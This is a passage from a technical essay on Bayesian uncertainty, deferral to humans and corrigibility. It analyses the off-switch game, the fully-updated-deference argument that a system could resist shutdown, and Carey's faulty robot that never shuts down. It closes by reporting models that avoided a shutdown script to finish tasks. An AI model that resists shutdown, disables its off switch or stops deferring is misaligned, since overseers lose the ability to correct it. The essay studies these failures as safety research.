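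The train system with two track sensors shows how. The sensors always agreed during training, so the data determine only the sum of their weights, a + b. In the exact posterior, if a is too high then b is probably too low, and the errors cancel when the readings match. The approximation discards this correlation. It gives each weight the variance it would have if the other were known, which is 1/(n + 1) after n days. After 100 days, the standard deviations of the predicted average delay are:

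| Sensor readings | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation | Temperature that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 51 |
| 1 and −1 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 101 |

The approximation is underconfident when the sensors agree and severely overconfident when they disagree. Odgers and colleagues prove that it overstates the variance on average over the training inputs whenever the weights have independent normal priors with equal variances. This overstatement grows with the number of weights. In a simulation with 1,024 inputs that all moved together, the approximate forecast was almost as uncertain as before training, even though the exact posterior was well concentrated.

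This could help explain why so many variational methods for networks use a cold posterior. The evidence for networks is preliminary. When the researchers increased a small network from 16 to 512 units per layer, its intervals around the same data widened. This effect cannot explain the results of Wenzel's group, who sampled the posterior instead of using a variational approximation.

Their sampler may have had a similar fault. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that batch noise and large steps spread the samples too widely, which cooling would offset. When they ran the earlier code on the film reviews with its default settings, T = 1 gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with about 81% in the original paper. They also measured how often methods that need less computation predicted the same class as HMC on CIFAR-10 test images. Separate HMC runs agreed with one another 94.0% of the time, while the best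 stochastic-gradient sampler agreed with HMC 92.7% of the time and the mean-field approximation 88.8%. A cold posterior effect found with one of these methods may therefore not be a property of the exact posterior.

### Why the two remedies point in opposite directions

Grünwald's work shows that the best learning rate can differ from 1 when the model is wrong, and some papers on cold posteriors cite it as a possible explanation. But the useful rates in that work were below 1, which corresponds to a warm posterior. The two cases differ in how closely the ordinary posterior fits the training data.

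Let L(θ) be the total log-loss of a candidate on the training data. Differentiating its average under the generalised posterior gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\eta}\big[L(\theta)\big]=-\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\eta}\big(L(\theta)\big).$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so a higher rate always makes posterior draws fit the training data at least as well. If a higher rate also improves forecasts of new data, the ordinary posterior was underfitting. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a cold posterior effect always implies underfitting, but that misspecification alone does not imply it, because a misspecified model can also overfit.

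In the regression with many easy points, ordinary Bayes fitted the noise, and a lower rate helped. A network trained on augmented photographs with clean labels learns too little from each label, so a higher rate helps. Cold posteriors correct this underfitting, but that does not explain what causes it. A user who knows only that the model is wrong cannot tell whether to raise or lower the rate. The theorem that the rate hardly affects forecasts in large samples does not cover these networks.

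### Inputs unlike the training data

Most of these experiments chose the best temperature using test data similar to the training data, which reveals little about a system's uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy on altered inputs is not a reliable guide to that uncertainty either. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, HMC at T = 1 was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the average of 50 ordinary networks. But HMC's confidence was slightly better at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers. It was lower for a randomly chosen house number than for a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photograph 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the 50 networks.

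Cooling can improve accuracy on altered inputs. When Izmailov's group added noise to handwritten digits, a very cold posterior was about as accurate as ordinary training, while the posterior at T = 1 was much less accurate. But cooling the whole posterior also reduces uncertainty that the data give no reason to reduce. In the earlier example of a failed track sensor, the exact posterior's 95% interval, 1 ± 1.39, contained the correct delay of 2. At T = 0.1, the interval would narrow to 1 ± 0.44 and exclude 2. Tempering only the likelihood would leave the interval almost unchanged.

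Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict in real regression datasets. They looked for the temperature that brought the mean-field forecasts closest to those of the exact posterior. This temperature was below 1 for test points like the training data, but higher, and often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. Tuning the temperature on ordinary test data would therefore often make the system more overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

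## How does overconfidence change the decision to defer?

A system should pass a decision to a human when its own expected loss exceeds the human's expected loss plus the loss from asking. A system with predictive overconfidence underestimates its own expected loss, so it keeps some decisions that it should hand over. If its stated uncertainty still ranks the inputs correctly from safest to riskiest, the user can usually solve the problem by lowering the uncertainty threshold at which it defers. Changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking if a wrong model has put the inputs in the wrong order.

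### The rule

Suppose a system receives an input x and can either answer or ask a human. Let r(x) be the expected loss of its best answer, h(x) the human's expected loss on the same input, and c the cost of asking, such as the human's time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the total loss as an average over inputs, where each input contributes either the system's loss or the loss from deferring. The choice at one input does not affect the others, so the total is smallest when the system takes the cheaper option every time:

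$$\text{defer when}\quad r(x)>h(x)+c.$$

Both expected losses depend on the true distribution of outcomes, not on the system's model of it. But the system can only use its own estimate of r(x), so overconfidence affects the decision through that estimate.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the classic version of the rule, which replaces the right-hand side with a fixed penalty for not answering. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for not answering, the system should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. *Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) derives the equivalent for numerical predictions under squared-error loss. The system should defer when the variance of the outcome at that input exceeds the penalty for not answering.

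Users often cannot assign a numerical penalty to deferral. They may prefer to set a maximum error rate for the answered cases, or the share of cases that the system must answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the best strategy has the same form in all these settings. The system answers when r(x) is below a threshold and defers when it is above, and only the value of the threshold differs.

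### When human skill varies

Chow's rule assumes that human review is equally good for every input. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call the more general problem learning to defer, because the system also learns where the human is reliable. They prove that a fixed penalty for deferring is the special case in which the human's loss never varies. In one of their examples, a system is bad at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, so under Chow's rule it would send those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the system should decide those cases itself.

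They also simulated a human who predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and reversed 30% of this human's predictions for younger defendants. The human was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two beat both by deferring to the human more often on older defendants, for whom the human was reliable. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the chance of a language-model agent failing matters less than whether stepping in would change the outcome.

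Mozannar and Sontag show that when the model is too simple, it can be a mistake to train a classifier and estimate the human's accuracy separately, then let whichever is more likely to be right decide. In their example, the human classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and a straight boundary would work well for the smaller group. A classifier limited to straight boundaries and trained on both groups will probably fit neither. If it learns to classify and defer together, it can leave the larger group to the human and fit the smaller one. The pseudo-true parameter depends on which inputs the model has to fit, so the best model for all inputs may not be the best for those the system doesn't defer.

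The human may also know something that the system doesn't, such as a signal failure that a dispatcher has heard about. The system can then use only the human's accuracy averaged over the hidden information (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*), so even the best deferral rule will sometimes choose the wrong decision-maker.

### Why epistemic uncertainty is not enough

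The rule needs the total expected error. With squared error as the loss, and averaging over training sets, this has three parts:

$$r(x)=\sigma^2(x)+b^2(x)+v(x).$$

Here σ² is the variance of the outcome itself, b is the systematic error in the system's prediction of the average outcome, and v is the variance of that prediction across training sets. The posterior's epistemic term is at best an estimate of v. The epistemic term and v both shrink towards zero as data accumulate, but b² remains if the model is wrong. If the system that fits a straight line to a sine wave used only the epistemic term to decide when to defer, it would eventually stop deferring, even where the line is far from the wave.

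Ignoring noise can be reasonable, however. Suppose the human knows the true average at every input but cannot predict the noise. The human's loss is then σ²(x), which appears on both sides of the rule and cancels, so the system should defer when b² + v exceeds the cost of asking. Deferring a case only because it is noisy would not reduce the expected loss. The system needs to estimate b² + v, its total error about the average, but the posterior's epistemic term leaves out b².

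Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* that the most widely used methods share this defect. They trained an ensemble of neural networks on a curve that was hard to learn in a region with almost no noise. The networks got the curve's shape wrong there in similar ways, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the systematic error raised the noise estimate instead. A deferral rule that used the sum of the two estimates would have counted at least some of this error, but only if the model's noise level could vary with the input.

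*Can we trust our models?* (2026) disputes this argument's general pessimism and holds that epistemic estimates can be trusted locally if they meet a calibration condition. But it also proves that under this condition the spread of a system's predictions cannot encode its bias.

Deferring on the spread of predictions can go wrong even when the model is right. In an appendix, Madras and colleagues describe a Bayesian network that samples several predictions for a yes-or-no question and defers when this score is high:

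$$\frac{s}{s+|\mu-0.5|},$$

where μ is the average predicted probability and s is the standard deviation of the samples. A prediction of 90% with a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.2. A prediction of 51% with a standard deviation of 0.001 scores only 0.09. The system would therefore ask about a case it expects to get right 90% of the time before one that is close to a coin toss.

### A system that is less accurate than it states

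Suppose an error causes a loss of 10, and deferring to a human who never makes mistakes causes a loss of 1. The system should then answer only if its chance of error is below 10%. If it assigns a 95% probability to its answer being correct, its expected loss is 0.5, so it answers. But if such answers are correct only 80% of the time, the average loss is 2 per case, compared with 1 for deferring.

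Overconfidence does this kind of harm only if it changes the decision:

| Stated chance of being right | Real chance | Decision | Average loss | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | Answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 80% | Answer | 2 | 1 |
| 85% | 60% | Ask | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 95% | Ask | 1 | 0.5 |

The harm also depends on how often the human is wrong. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral as a fixed cost β, plus α if the human is wrong. In this example, α is 10 and β is 1. If the human is wrong 5% of the time, deferring costs 1.5 on average, and the system that is right 80% of the time should still have deferred. If the human is wrong 15% of the time, deferring costs 2.5 on average, so the overconfident system is right not to defer, but only by accident.

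### When a new threshold is enough

Franc and colleagues call a score a proper uncertainty score if it ranks inputs in the same order as r(x). When the penalty for deferring is fixed, such a score is enough to decide when to defer, because the decision depends only on which inputs are above the threshold. Suppose the system's stated chance of error is always a quarter of the real one. If the user lowers the threshold from 10% to 2.5%, the system defers on the same inputs as a system with accurate probabilities and a 10% threshold.

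A stricter threshold would also work for the irregular train, whose delays vary twice as much as the model assumes, because longer connections are safer both in the model and in reality, so the model ranks them correctly. With a mean delay of one minute and a 1% limit on the chance of missing a connection, the system accepts connections of 3.3 minutes, but passengers would miss about 12% of them. Meeting the limit actually takes 5.7 minutes. To require that much time, the system would have to accept a connection only if it calculated the chance of missing it as below about one in 600,000. The user can't get this number from the model alone and would have to find it from data on missed connections.

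If a human has time to review a fixed share of cases, such as the riskiest 10%, the system only needs to rank cases correctly by risk. Denis and colleagues can set the review threshold using inputs with no recorded outcomes, because they only need to count the inputs on each side. A system that underestimates every error by the same factor will still choose the right cases, since it ranks them in the same order.

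For the same reason, better calibration may not improve the choice of cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw output scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities. Temperature scaling made the stated confidence more accurate, but barely improved accuracy on the cases the system kept at any given deferral rate. Averaging five networks improved the ranking and helped most. Recalibration is still useful when costs set the threshold, because it then changes which cases the system keeps. Costs set the threshold for the system that was 95% sure, and recalibration would have halved its loss.

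Moving a single threshold may not be enough when human skill varies. Keep the same costs, and suppose again that the stated chance of error is a quarter of the real one:

| | System's real error rate | Stated error rate | Human's error rate | Real loss if it answers | Stated loss if it answers | Loss if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 40% | 10% | 20% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Case B | 8% | 2% | 1% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

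The system should ask the human about A and answer B itself. By its own estimates, answering is better by 2 for A and by 0.9 for B, so any fixed bonus for deferring that made it ask about A would also make it ask about B. Instead, the user has to correct the system's estimated error rates, in this example by multiplying them by four, before comparing them with the human's.

### When no threshold works

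In the regression with many easy points, the best candidate has an error variance of 0.025 for every input. This is correct on average, but the real variance is 0 for half of the inputs and 0.05 for the other half. A system that settled on this candidate, as safe-Bayes is designed to do, would have the right coefficients but still be unable to tell when to ask for help.

If asking costs less than 0.05, the system should answer the easy inputs and ask about the hard ones. Since every input has the same stated variance, any threshold makes the system either answer everything or ask about everything:

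| Total cost of deferring | Average loss, asking only about hard inputs | Average loss, stated variance of 0.025 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 (asks about everything) |
| 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.02 (asks about everything) |
| 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.025 (answers everything) |
| 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.025 (answers everything) |

Denis and colleagues give a formula for the extra loss. If the predictions themselves are correct, it is the average over all inputs of |σ²(x) − λ| where the decision is wrong and zero where it is right, with λ the penalty for deferring. When λ is 0.03, the system wrongly answers the hard inputs, half of the total, and loses an extra 0.02 on each. The average extra loss is therefore 0.01, as in the table.

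This loss can be avoided only if the easy inputs look different from the rest. In the regression they do, because all their covariates are zero, but the model assumes constant noise and so cannot use this fact. If all the inputs looked the same, 0.025 would be the correct variance for each, and the best policy would be to treat them all alike.

Before the posterior has fully concentrated, its epistemic term is slightly larger for the hard inputs, because their covariates are not zero. A threshold could then separate the two groups, but only by luck. If the hard, noisy inputs were the ones with covariates near zero, the term would be larger for the easy inputs instead. If a system stated a variance of 0.03 for the easy inputs and 0.02 for the hard ones, its stated variance would still be right on average. But with a deferral cost of 0.025, it would defer on the easy inputs and answer the hard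 ones, for an average loss of 0.0375. Answering everything or deferring on everything would give an average loss of only 0.025.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version for classification. Suppose a deferral rule's estimate of the human's accuracy is correct on average within certain groups of inputs. The rule is optimal only if those groups are fine enough to show where the human does better than the system. Calibration over all inputs together does not meet this condition, and a more skilled human may require finer groups.

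*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and deferrals when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The same approach would work for a system that assumes a standard deviation of 1 minute for both the irregular train and the punctual one, when the punctual train's real value is half a minute. The system calculates the same risk for both trains, although the irregular one needs a connection of 5.7 minutes and the punctual one only 2.2. For a four-minute connection, a single threshold would make the system either accept both trains or defer on both, and either choice is wrong for one of them. A separate threshold for each train solves the problem, provided the user knows that the trains differ.

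The ranking can greatly affect how many errors the human catches. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a reliable human can review a fifth of its cases. If the system ranks its cases perfectly, the human catches every error. If its ranking is no better than chance, the human catches only a fifth of the errors, and 16% of all decisions are still wrong. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. Part of the shortfall is due to noise that no score could predict. The shortfall also grew when they corrupted the test photographs more heavily.

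Training a second model to predict the system's errors can reveal a poor ranking. If the second model predicts them better than the system's own confidence does, that confidence leaves out useful information. In the regression, a second model that saw the covariates could learn that the squared error is 0 for easy inputs and about 0.05 for hard ones. When Rabanser and Papernot tried this on CIFAR-100, the second model's advantage over a single network grew during training, but it had almost no advantage over an ensemble.

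### Asking too often

An underconfident system wastes human attention. In the earlier example, a system with 80% confidence that is right 95% of the time incurs a loss of 1 by deferring for review, when answering would have an average loss of 0.5. For the punctual train, the system estimates a 2.3% chance of missing a three-minute connection, so it defers to the dispatcher, although passengers would actually miss the connection about once in 30,000 days. If the system's confidence still ranks cases correctly, the user can fix this by making it defer less readily.

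If an error carries a loss of 10 and a reliable review a loss of 1, an unnecessary review adds at most 1 to the loss, while answering a case that should have gone to the human can add up to 9. This favours caution, but only if the human remains reliable however many cases arrive. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper therefore lets the human's side of the deferral rule change over time. If fatigue explains the decline, every unnecessary review also makes later reviews less valuable.

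Which cases a system defers can also affect the human. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that three deferral methods deferred cases from rare classes far more often than cases from common ones. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the systems deferred about 10% of all cases, they deferred 38% to 48% of that class.

In one experiment, 226 people classified 150 galaxy images that a system had deferred. People whose images came mostly from one class were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced set. Exploratory analysis suggested that they expected a more even mix and doubted their judgement when one answer kept recurring. The task required no expertise, so the effect may be smaller for radiologists. But if it carries over to experts, the human's expected loss depends partly on the deferral rule,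 and accuracy measured on ordinary cases may overstate how much the human can help.

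## Would a system that is unsure what people want keep deferring to them?

A deferral rule compares losses, so it works only if the system knows what counts as a loss. A system that is unsure what people want has a posterior over their preferences, and a person's decision to stop it is evidence about those preferences. Some researchers hope that this uncertainty gives AI systems a lasting reason to accept being stopped. The reason is sound in a simple model with a rational human, but it weakens very quickly as the system becomes more certain about what people want, and it can disappear when the system's model of their preferences is wrong.

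### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider a robot designed to do what is best for a human. It has an action in mind but is unsure of the action's value to the human, U, which may be negative. It can do one of three things:

- act at once, which gives the human U;
- switch itself off, which gives 0;
- propose the action and let the human decide, which gives U if the human allows it and 0 if the human switches the robot off.

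A rational human who knows U allows the action only if U is at least 0. Deferring is then worth 𝔼[max(U, 0)], and the better of the other two options is worth max(𝔼[U], 0). Deferring is never worth less, and it is worth more whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. So if asking has no downside, even a very confident robot should ask.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is normal with mean m above 0 and standard deviation s. With φ and Φ for the standard normal density and distribution function,

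$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]=\int_0^\infty u\,\frac1s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{u-m}{s}\right)du=m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac ms\right)+s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac ms\right).$$

Without asking, the robot would act and expect m. Subtracting m gives the value of asking:

$$\Delta=s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac ms\right)-m\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac ms\right).$$

This is the average harm that the human would prevent. For m = 1 it falls steeply as s gets smaller:

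| s | Chance that the action is harmful | Value of asking | Human error rate above which asking does not pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.396 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.42% |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 1 in 560,000 |

If asking reduces utility by 0.01, the robot asks only when s is above about 0.58, so it asks when s is 1 but not when s is 0.5. Suppose s should be 1, but the robot has counted every piece of evidence four times, which halves s to 0.5. The robot then acts without asking and gets 0.073 less utility on average than it would by asking.

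Raising s artificially can make the system less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy signal of the human's preferences. The robot produced the most value when its stated uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When people make mistakes

People sometimes stop a good action or allow a bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and C the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done. For a normal belief, they show that

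$$\Delta=s^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|m|\,P(C).$$

The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human's choices depend strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. If the human is rational, the formula reduces to the one above. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

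The last column of the table uses a simpler kind of error, in which the human gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε. Each error reduces the payoff by |U|, so asking is worth Δ − ε𝔼|U|, where Δ is now the value of asking a rational human. At s = 0.5, the system stops deferring if the error rate is above 0.42%, even with no penalty for asking.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) applies the same kind of error to an assistant that may book a hotel for its user, Alice. The assistant treats every value from −10 to 90 as equally likely to be the booking's value to Alice. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answers are perfectly reliable. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, booking without asking is better by the assistant's own estimate.

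The example also shows that deferring differs from learning. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant loses nothing by hearing Alice's answer, because it would book regardless of what she said. Deferring would mean giving up the option of ignoring her. Ignoring her can be reasonable if the assistant's prior is good, but Neth points out that people proposed making systems uncertain about preferences because they could not write down the right reward function. Writing down the right prior over preferences is presumably just as hard.

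A system that is unsure what people want may not always defer, even to a rational human. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies cases in which the human and the AI system each have information the other lacks. The human may reasonably stop an action that the system has good private evidence for, so the system may do better by disabling the off switch. Giving the human more information can make the system defer less.

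### When the model of preferences is wrong

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that learns what a human wants from a series of orders. Each action has features, such as speed or cost, and the human's preferences are a set of weights on those features. A robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better if the human makes mistakes. As it learns the weights, it increasingly ignores bad orders.

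A robot can misinterpret an order when the human cares about a feature that the robot's model lacks. Suppose the model has two features, and three actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on them. The middle action is never the single best choice, whatever weights the features are given. If the human orders it because it is quieter, and the model has no feature for noise, the robot can only treat the order as a mistake.

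In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards too many features. They also found that misjudging how error-prone the human is doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses maximum likelihood, but can change those of a fully Bayesian robot. A Bayesian robot that overestimates human reliability treats each order as stronger evidence than it is, much as if its learning rate were too high.

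Their remedy is a trial period in which the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model, given only the current order, would have chosen the same action. If agreement is poor, the robot keeps obeying. This improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm when none were missing.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the check depends on the same model that may be faulty. If a robot mistakes two different actions for one, it will see the human choose what looks like the same action every time and conclude that its predictions are perfect. It may then always carry out the worse of the two. If the better one was shutting down, a robot that never shuts down could pass the check.

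Carey's main example is a programming error. A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human reveals about θ. In the 5% of cases where the error occurs and θ is 1, the human loses 50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average payoff, which outweighs the gains from all the others.

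Adding a shutdown instruction does not help if the faulty system decides whether to follow it. The system's uncertainty about θ is accurate but irrelevant, because the system assigns zero probability to the error it has. Forcing it to shut down on command raises the average to 0.9, but the losses return if it can take a route where the human has no chance to give the command.

More generally, *The Specification Trap* (2025) notes that these systems are unsure which utility function people have, but treat it as certain that a utility function is the right way to describe human values. If it isn't, every hypothesis they consider is wrong, and a narrow posterior shows only which one fits people's behaviour best.

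### When there is nothing left to learn

The article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that uncertainty cannot make a system defer permanently. A system has reason to defer only if people's behaviour reveals what they want. But then it might do better to avoid shutdown, watch people until it has learned all it can, and act directly on its estimate of what they want. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown. A wrong prior then has the same effect as a wrong fixed goal.

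The off-switch game shows how soon a system could stop asking people before it acts. Suppose its estimate of the action's value, m, stays at 1, while the standard deviation, s, falls as 2/√n after n observations. If asking reduces the payoff by 0.01, it stops being worthwhile after the twelfth observation. This would be harmless if the action really were worth 1, but the system would stop asking just as confidently if its model lacked a feature that makes the action harmful.

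Some uncertainty may never go away. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action is optimal for two goals, a system that sees a perfectly rational person choose it cannot be certain which goal is right. If the same actions are optimal for both goals in every situation the system sees, further observation will not help it tell them apart. According to the article on updated deference, this lasting uncertainty does not restore a reason to defer, because a system that cannot reduce its uncertainty will average over the possible goals and act as if it had a fixed one.

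Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the argument as part of a dispute between MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, and CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. One reply, *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, says the argument is not a strong reason to abandon uncertainty about preferences, though the approach may have other fatal problems. In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says the disagreement is about the prior. He argues that someone still has to write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer with unlimited data, and that many researchers wanted deference as protection in case nobody can.

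The argument is weaker when people keep learning things that the system cannot observe. A dispatcher who has just heard about a signal failure knows something the system doesn't, even if the system knows exactly what passengers want. But this gives the system a reason to defer only if it can get that information solely through the dispatcher's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information is available, as well as on calibration.

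### A cautious posterior as a safeguard

Another proposal uses a separate Bayesian system to block dangerous actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that considers several theories about the world, one of which is assumed to be correct. Averaging their predictions can underestimate the risk of harm if the correct theory is given little weight. Using the highest prediction of harm avoids this, but a single implausible theory could then block every action. The proposed method therefore looks for a theory that is both cautious and plausible.

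If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the method multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm that theory predicts, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the real probability of harm is no higher than this theory's prediction.

For other data, the method ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list. As long as it does, the most pessimistic prediction from any theory on the list is an upper bound on harm.

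The drawback is excessive caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues tested the safeguard on a task with 1,024 possible reward rules, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. With a very small α, the safeguard rejected almost every action. With a large α, it allowed enough dangerous actions that explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing one. At intermediate settings, it performed about as well as the ordinary posterior average.

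Keeping several theories helps when the data cannot tell them apart. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when sensors record it. Both fit the data equally well until someone tampers with the sensors. A safeguard that keeps both theories can reject the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering counts as harm under the theory that predicts harm.

These guarantees require the true theory to have positive prior probability. Bengio and colleagues remark that when it is missing, the posterior settles on the closest theories, but these can badly underestimate harm. A safeguard with a 1% limit would approve the irregular train's four-minute connection, although passengers miss it far more than 1% of the time. Choosing pessimistically among the remaining theories would not help after many days, because they all have nearly the same mean and the same wrong standard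 deviation. Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds based on partial theories as an open problem.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to remove the need for a complete true hypothesis. In Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a hypothesis assigns each action a convex set of probability distributions. The environment may choose any of them, and choose differently each time. Such a hypothesis is true if the real distribution always lies in the set. The system judges an action by its worst case,

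$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f],$$

where Ψ is the set and f is the reward. For a robot among people, the hypothesis could be precise about how objects move and vague about how people behave.

For the irregular train, a hypothesis could specify only that delays have a mean of 1 minute and a standard deviation of at most 2 minutes. This is true whatever the distribution's shape. The worst-case chance of missing a four-minute connection is then 4/13, or 31%, so the system would ask the dispatcher. But to keep that worst-case chance below 1%, the system would need a connection of 20.9 minutes, when 5.7 would be enough. A vaguer hypothesis is more likely to be true, but it makes the system defer more often.

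Appel and Kosoy prove that, for suitable classes of hypotheses, a system can learn to earn, on average, nearly as much reward as the best true hypothesis guarantees. At least one hypothesis must still be true, though it can leave much more unspecified than an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis does. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working infra-Bayesian learner, for decisions with a few outcomes and no changing state. It had lower worst-case regret than classical learners when some probabilities were left completely unspecified. This is evidence that the method can be implemented, but not that it would work for anything as complicated as human preferences.

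Choosing by the worst case does not guarantee deference either. Suppose the robot in the off-switch game has m = 1 but allows that s could be 0.5 or 1, and asking lowers the payoff by 0.01. Asking is worth 0.994 if s is 0.5 and 1.073 if s is 1. Acting is worth 1 either way, which is better than the worst case for asking, so the robot acts. If s is 0.5 and m could be 1 or −1, the robot switches itself off, because asking could be worth slightly less than 0. Neth adds that systems without precise probabilities sometimes prefer not to receive free information. The infra-Bayesian update rule may avoid this, since it keeps later choices consistent with earlier plans, and a plan can always ignore information.

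### Should deference rest on uncertainty at all?

Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so it works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks obeying commands and preserving the off switch above the task, so the system considers the task only when choosing between options that are equal on both counts. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also considers giving shutdown absolute priority. Under such a ranking, even complete confidence in the task's value would not justify resisting shutdown.

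*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what the human wants. This holds for a robot that weighs keeping the switch against doing its task, and giving the switch absolute priority would prevent that weighing.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that such strong measures are necessary, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and a system that cares about people's wishes would take it seriously. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, and Carey's faulty system shows how it can fail. Thorstad replies that falling short of perfect alignment is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That is plausible for many errors, but a shutdown mechanism is most needed for errors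 that would lead a system to ignore such a warning.

Fixed designs can also reduce performance, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. One design trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 100, a neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages about 50, while an agent free to choose the long run would earn 100.

A written rule is easier to implement but less certain to work. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs to finish a task. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Giving the instruction priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. In a later study at Google DeepMind, explaining how to comply eliminated the behaviour in three leading models.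 The wording of the instructions affected whether models complied, and none of these tasks involved serious harm.

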